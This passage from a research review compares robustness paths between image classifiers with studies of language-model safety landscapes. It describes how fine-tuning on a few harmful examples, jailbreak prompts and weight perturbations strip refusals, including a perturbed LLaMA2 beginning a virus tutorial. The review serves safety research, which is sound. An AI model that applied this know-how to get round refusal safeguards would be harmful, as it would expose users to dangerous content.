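| Path search | 46.21% | 51.86% | 46.23% | 41.47% |
| Path search from one model | 46.10% | 48.92% | 46.39% | 42.03% |

The headline gain is 6 points in accuracy under the worst of the three attacks, from 40.14% to 46.21%. On the stricter measure in the last column, the gain is about 3 points. Path search also takes more training. Wang and colleagues count 200 epochs for each method, but they count models trained in parallel only once. If every model is counted, path search takes 400 epochs, although some of them need less computation because they involve only one kind of attack.

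The one-model variant did about as well as the full search, even though its endpoints started out close together. In backdoor repair, close endpoints can leave the backdoor in place because training on clean data moves the bend very little. Here the training loss measures robustness directly, so training can move the bend wherever the endpoints lie.

A later test with stronger attacks found a smaller advantage. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, compared MSD with ERMC, a variant of the path method that connects an ℓ1-trained and an ℓ∞-trained model. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, whereas the 2023 comparison relied mainly on PGD. On CIFAR-100, ERMC correctly classified 15.86% of images under all three kinds of attack, and MSD 15.21%. On ImageNet-100 the figures were 37.52% and 35.84%. ERMC was clearly worse under ℓ1 attacks, with 17.42% against MSD's 24.85% on CIFAR-100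 and 42.18% against 62.10% on ImageNet-100.

Zhang and Wang argue that choosing a single network from a path wastes much of the path's benefit. On their curves, networks near each end were strongest against the attack used to train that end, while resistance to ℓ2 attacks peaked at two points in between. They therefore took four specialized networks from the curve, kept separate versions of only the most sensitive layers, and added a router that picks one of the four for each image. The share of CIFAR-100 images that withstood all three attacks rose to 18.23%.

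An attacker can also target the router. Zhang and Wang tested an ℓ∞ attack that also steers images towards the ℓ1 specialist, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 14.58%, below the 15.86% that ERMC achieved against the three standard attacks. When they allowed more specialised networks into the pool, accuracy mostly rose under the standard attacks but fell to 9.74% under the steering attack.

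## From paths between image classifiers to the safety of language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but a little further training can undo this. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi, Chen and others found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA2 comply with most such requests.

In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' weights. ShengYun Peng of Georgia Tech, who led the work, is not the Peng whose team devised the reordering method for backdoors.

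### Moving the weights of a language model

The study starts from an aligned model, one whose developers have already trained it to refuse harmful requests. Here θ stands for all the weights of that model, and no longer for the bend of a curve. Each tested network has the weights θ + αd, where d is a direction in weight space and α sets how far to move along it. Peng, Chen and colleagues chose d in two ways:

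- **Random direction.** They drew a random number for every weight, then rescaled the numbers so that in each layer d was as long as the layer's own weights. At α = 0.1, every layer moves by a tenth of its own length.
- **Interpolation.** They took d to be the difference between two existing models. The first model is then at α = 0 and the second at α = 1, with a straight line between them.

They also drew surfaces by combining two directions. None of this requires any training beyond that of the models themselves.

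The main tests covered four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: LLaMA2 Chat, LLaMA3 Instruct, Mistral Instruct v0.2, and Vicuna v1.5. At each of about 20 positions along a direction, the model received the first 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. A program searched each reply for stock refusal phrases and counted any reply without one as a successful attack.

This count is fast but crude. The base version of LLaMA2, which has no safety training, answered some requests by repeating its system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), and the program counted the repeated text as a refusal. But the main finding does not depend on the count. The curves kept their shape when Peng, Chen and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe, and when they switched to a second set of requests.

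### The safety basin and the VISAGE score

In all four models, small random changes to the weights left the refusals intact. Beyond a certain distance from the original weights, the attack success rate rose sharply, almost in a single step. Peng, Chen and colleagues use the term "safety basin" for the region around an aligned model's weights within which random changes leave its safety intact. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion one.

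A model can leave the basin and still write well. Along one random direction, LLaMA2 at α = −0.25 solved a simple arithmetic problem and also began a tutorial on creating computer viruses. At α = 0.25 it refused to write the tutorial but gave a confused answer to the arithmetic problem. At −0.5 and 0.5 it produced only fragments of words, which count as successful attacks because they contain no refusal.

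To compare models, the team defined a score called VISAGE (volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation). For a single direction it is

VISAGE = E[ S_max − S(α) ], over points where S(α) < S_max,

where S(α) is the attack success rate at α, S_max is its highest possible value (100), and E is the average over α drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. A higher score means a safer neighbourhood. The published scores average three random directions, because in a test with eight directions on LLaMA2 the first three already gave nearly the final average.

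Suppose five evenly spaced points, from α = −0.5 to α = 0.5, have attack success rates of 100, 20, 0, 10 and 100. The condition removes the first and last points. The other three have safety margins of 80, 100 and 90, so the score is their average, 90. If the removed points counted as zeros, the score would be 54.

Read literally, the condition makes the score almost independent of the basin's width. A model with rates of 100, 100, 0, 100 and 100 would score a perfect 100, although its basin is much narrower than in the first example. Peng, Chen and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately in future work. But a user who plans to fine-tune a model needs to know how far the edge is, which depends on the width.

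### Fine-tuning, system prompts and jailbreaks

Peng, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on harmful examples for five epochs, changing all the weights. The table gives the attack success rate on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

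The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer, and the team concludes that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning in advance. Two models are very little evidence for this, the gap between them is at most 4 percentage points, and ten examples were enough to ruin the safety of both.

To track the damage, they saved LLaMA2's weights after each epoch and projected them onto the line between the aligned model and the final one. Each epoch moved the model further from its starting point, until it left the basin. When they mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, the model stayed inside the basin, and attack success was 0.2% for LLaMA2 and 1.3% for Vicuna. They chose that line for the projection because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the path of fine-tuning and misses most of the movement. This is also a problem for VISAGE, which samples only random directions.

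System prompts changed the scores considerably. Removing the default prompt lowered Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1's score from 74.11 to 20.78, but LLaMA2's only from 85.32 to 80.68. A role-playing prompt that told the model to be absolutely obedient usually lowered scores less than having no prompt did, and it slightly raised LLaMA2's score. Peng, Chen and colleagues write that LLaMA2's default prompt, which spells out safety rules, improves safety across models. In their results, it raised Mistral v0.1's score to 85.66 but lowered Mistral v0.2's from 82.04 to 73.69 and Vicuna v1.3's from 82.03 to 80.18. Small differences may mean little, since the paper lists Vicuna v1.5's default score as 77.37 in one place and 73.26 in another.

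They also tried jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get past a model's refusals. Many of these stopped working when the weights changed slightly, so a developer might defend a model by adding a little noise to its weights before each reply. The LLaMA2 result comes from six prompts, only four of which worked on the unchanged model. The team notes that an attacker could respond by designing prompts against several perturbed copies of the model at once.

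### How the two methods compare

The 2020 study of paths and the 2024 study of safety both test networks at different points in weight space. Zhao and colleagues trained a curve between two models and measured loss, accuracy and attack success along it. The 2024 study mostly moved away from a single model in untrained directions and measured how often the model refused harmful requests. It also interpolated between two models, but along a straight line. The path method also produces a usable repaired network, whereas the safety landscape is mainly a way to measure risk.

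The 2024 paper cites the 2020 one only once, in an introductory list of studies that used landscapes to understand neural networks. It is not presented as a continuation of the earlier paper, so the connection between the two is that they use similar methods.

The two studies are most alike in showing that one measure can stay steady while another changes. A path between networks can keep ordinary loss low and still cross a robustness barrier, and a perturbed LLaMA2 can write fluently after it has stopped refusing. But random noise ruined the image classifiers' clean accuracy and left the backdoor working, while in LLaMA2 the refusals could disappear before the fluency did. The amounts of noise are not comparable, but the contrast suggests that how well a behaviour survives random changes depends on the behaviour and has little to do with whether it is desirable.

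### Directions that random sampling misses

Sampling directions at random gives little information about the few that do the most damage. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared random directions with the most damaging ones in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. The study was led by Huanran Chen of Tsinghua University, who is not connected to Pin-Yu Chen's project. The team tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on safety, general knowledge, mathematics and coding.

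Chen, Wei and colleagues found wide basins for all four abilities in random directions. Peng, Chen and colleagues had concluded that the basin shape was unique to safety, because scores on knowledge questions changed gradually. Chen, Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the scoring. The earlier test used the probabilities a model gave to answers, which change smoothly, while they marked each generated answer right or wrong. All-or-nothing marking may therefore explain part of the sharp edge, but they argue that it doesn't explain all of it, since inside a basin the wording of an answer often changed while the answer stayed correct.

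They then searched for the worst direction, using training steps that raised the loss as much as possible while keeping the length of the move fixed. Even the smallest move they plotted in that direction destroyed every ability. Fine-tuning came out in between:

- A harmless further round of training by Qwen's developers followed a direction much like a random one.
- Training on Alpaca, a common set of ordinary instructions, followed a direction with a narrower basin.
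- Ten steps on harmful AdvBench data followed a direction in which safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities survived. For safety, this was close to the worst case.

Chen, Wei and colleagues put the radius of Qwen2.5-7B's basin in random directions at about 251. A short harmful fine-tuning run on AdvBench moved the weights by 0.071, so a random move would have to be about 3,500 times as long to reach the basin's edge. They also proved that a basin that is wide in random directions gives some protection in every direction, at least for a copy of the model with noise added to its weights. But for this model the guarantee covers only moves of up to about 0.01, which the AdvBench run exceeded.

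The exact size of the basin is less certain. The team reports that over 90% of random directions leave safety unchanged with noise of 0.01 per weight, but in the example whose scores they list, safety stays constant only up to 0.001.

Random directions may still be informative about ordinary fine-tuning. When the same team trained a small GPT-2 model with noise added to its weights, the model withstood noise better and forgot less during later fine-tuning. The team calls the correspondence between withstanding noise and forgetting less strict, but one of its comparisons contradicts this. A model trained with continuous dropout, another way of injecting noise, had a loss of 3.45 under a certain amount of weight noise, against 4.62 for a normally trained model. After fine-tuning on web text had moved the weights equally far, its loss was 6.73, against 4.90. These tests measured general language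 ability, not safety.

Simple geometry explains how a wide basin and a sharp drop can exist around the same model. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, approximate the alignment lost in a small move Δ as

loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where the matrix F describes how strongly the model's answers respond to changes in its weights. For a random move of length η in a space of n weights, the expected loss is η²/(2n) times the sum of F's eigenvalues. Suppose that only one direction matters and has curvature λ. A move straight along it costs λη²/2, while a random move of the same length costs λη²/(2n) on average. With 7 billion weights, the random move would have to be about 84,000 times as long to do the same damage.

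Springer and colleagues argue that even when fine-tuning begins at right angles to the sensitive directions, the curvature of the new task's loss can bend its path towards them. Under their assumptions, which include that the aligned model starts out optimal, the loss of alignment grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling a short run could multiply the damage by 16. A score measured in random directions at the starting point would not reflect this bending.

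In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction in which a model's weights can change safely. They defined the alignment direction as the weights of an aligned model minus those of its unaligned base model. They then measured how far each model could move along this direction, and along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, before safety fell below a threshold.

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction |
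|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

The tolerance was 13 to 67 times as large along the alignment direction. Yang and colleagues call this shape a narrow safety basin. An average over random directions would hide this difference.

Their explanation goes too far, because only some of the directions at right angles to the alignment direction can be dangerous. They say that moves at right angles to it quickly destroy safety. The harmful directions are nearly at right angles to it, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 (0 means exactly at right angles), but so are random directions, with a similarity of 0.0085, and small random moves are safe.

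Yang and colleagues used the idea to fine-tune models with a penalty on weight changes perpendicular to the alignment direction. In one test, they trained Llama-2 to sort news articles on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. The model gave unsafe replies 4.0% of the time, compared with 17.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, with the same task accuracy. The method worked in this test, but it is unclear why. If the alignment direction is a single direction among millions, penalising changes in all the others amounts to penalising almost any change. A run that penalised all changes equally would show whether the direction matters.

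Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give another reason for doubt. In five Llama and Qwen models, they kept only the part of a fine-tuning update that lay along the main directions of alignment. Compared with keeping the part along random directions, this increased both the usefulness gained from useful training and the harmfulness gained from harmful training. Removing the alignment directions from a mixed update lowered both usefulness and harmfulness. The model seems to change easily along these directions, whatever it is learning.

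The landscape may also change during fine-tuning, and a score measured beforehand cannot include that change. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that alignment flattens the curvature related to safety, and that harmless fine-tuning concentrates it again in late layers.

Pin-Yu Chen's own later theory also points beyond random directions. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, consider fine-tuning that may move the weights by at most ε. They prove that

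safety gap after fine-tuning ≤ Lε + safety gap before,

where the safety gap is the model's excess loss on the alignment data, and L limits how fast that loss can change anywhere within the allowed distance. L has to cover the steepest direction, which VISAGE is very unlikely to sample. Their experiments confirm that a tighter limit preserves more of the original alignment and leaves less room to learn the new task, although the alignment data were general instructions and answers, so the test did not measure refusals.

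*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025), which Chen co-wrote, also found that safety training survived later fine-tuning better when its examples were unlike the fine-tuning data. The share of harmful replies was up to 10.33 percentage points lower.
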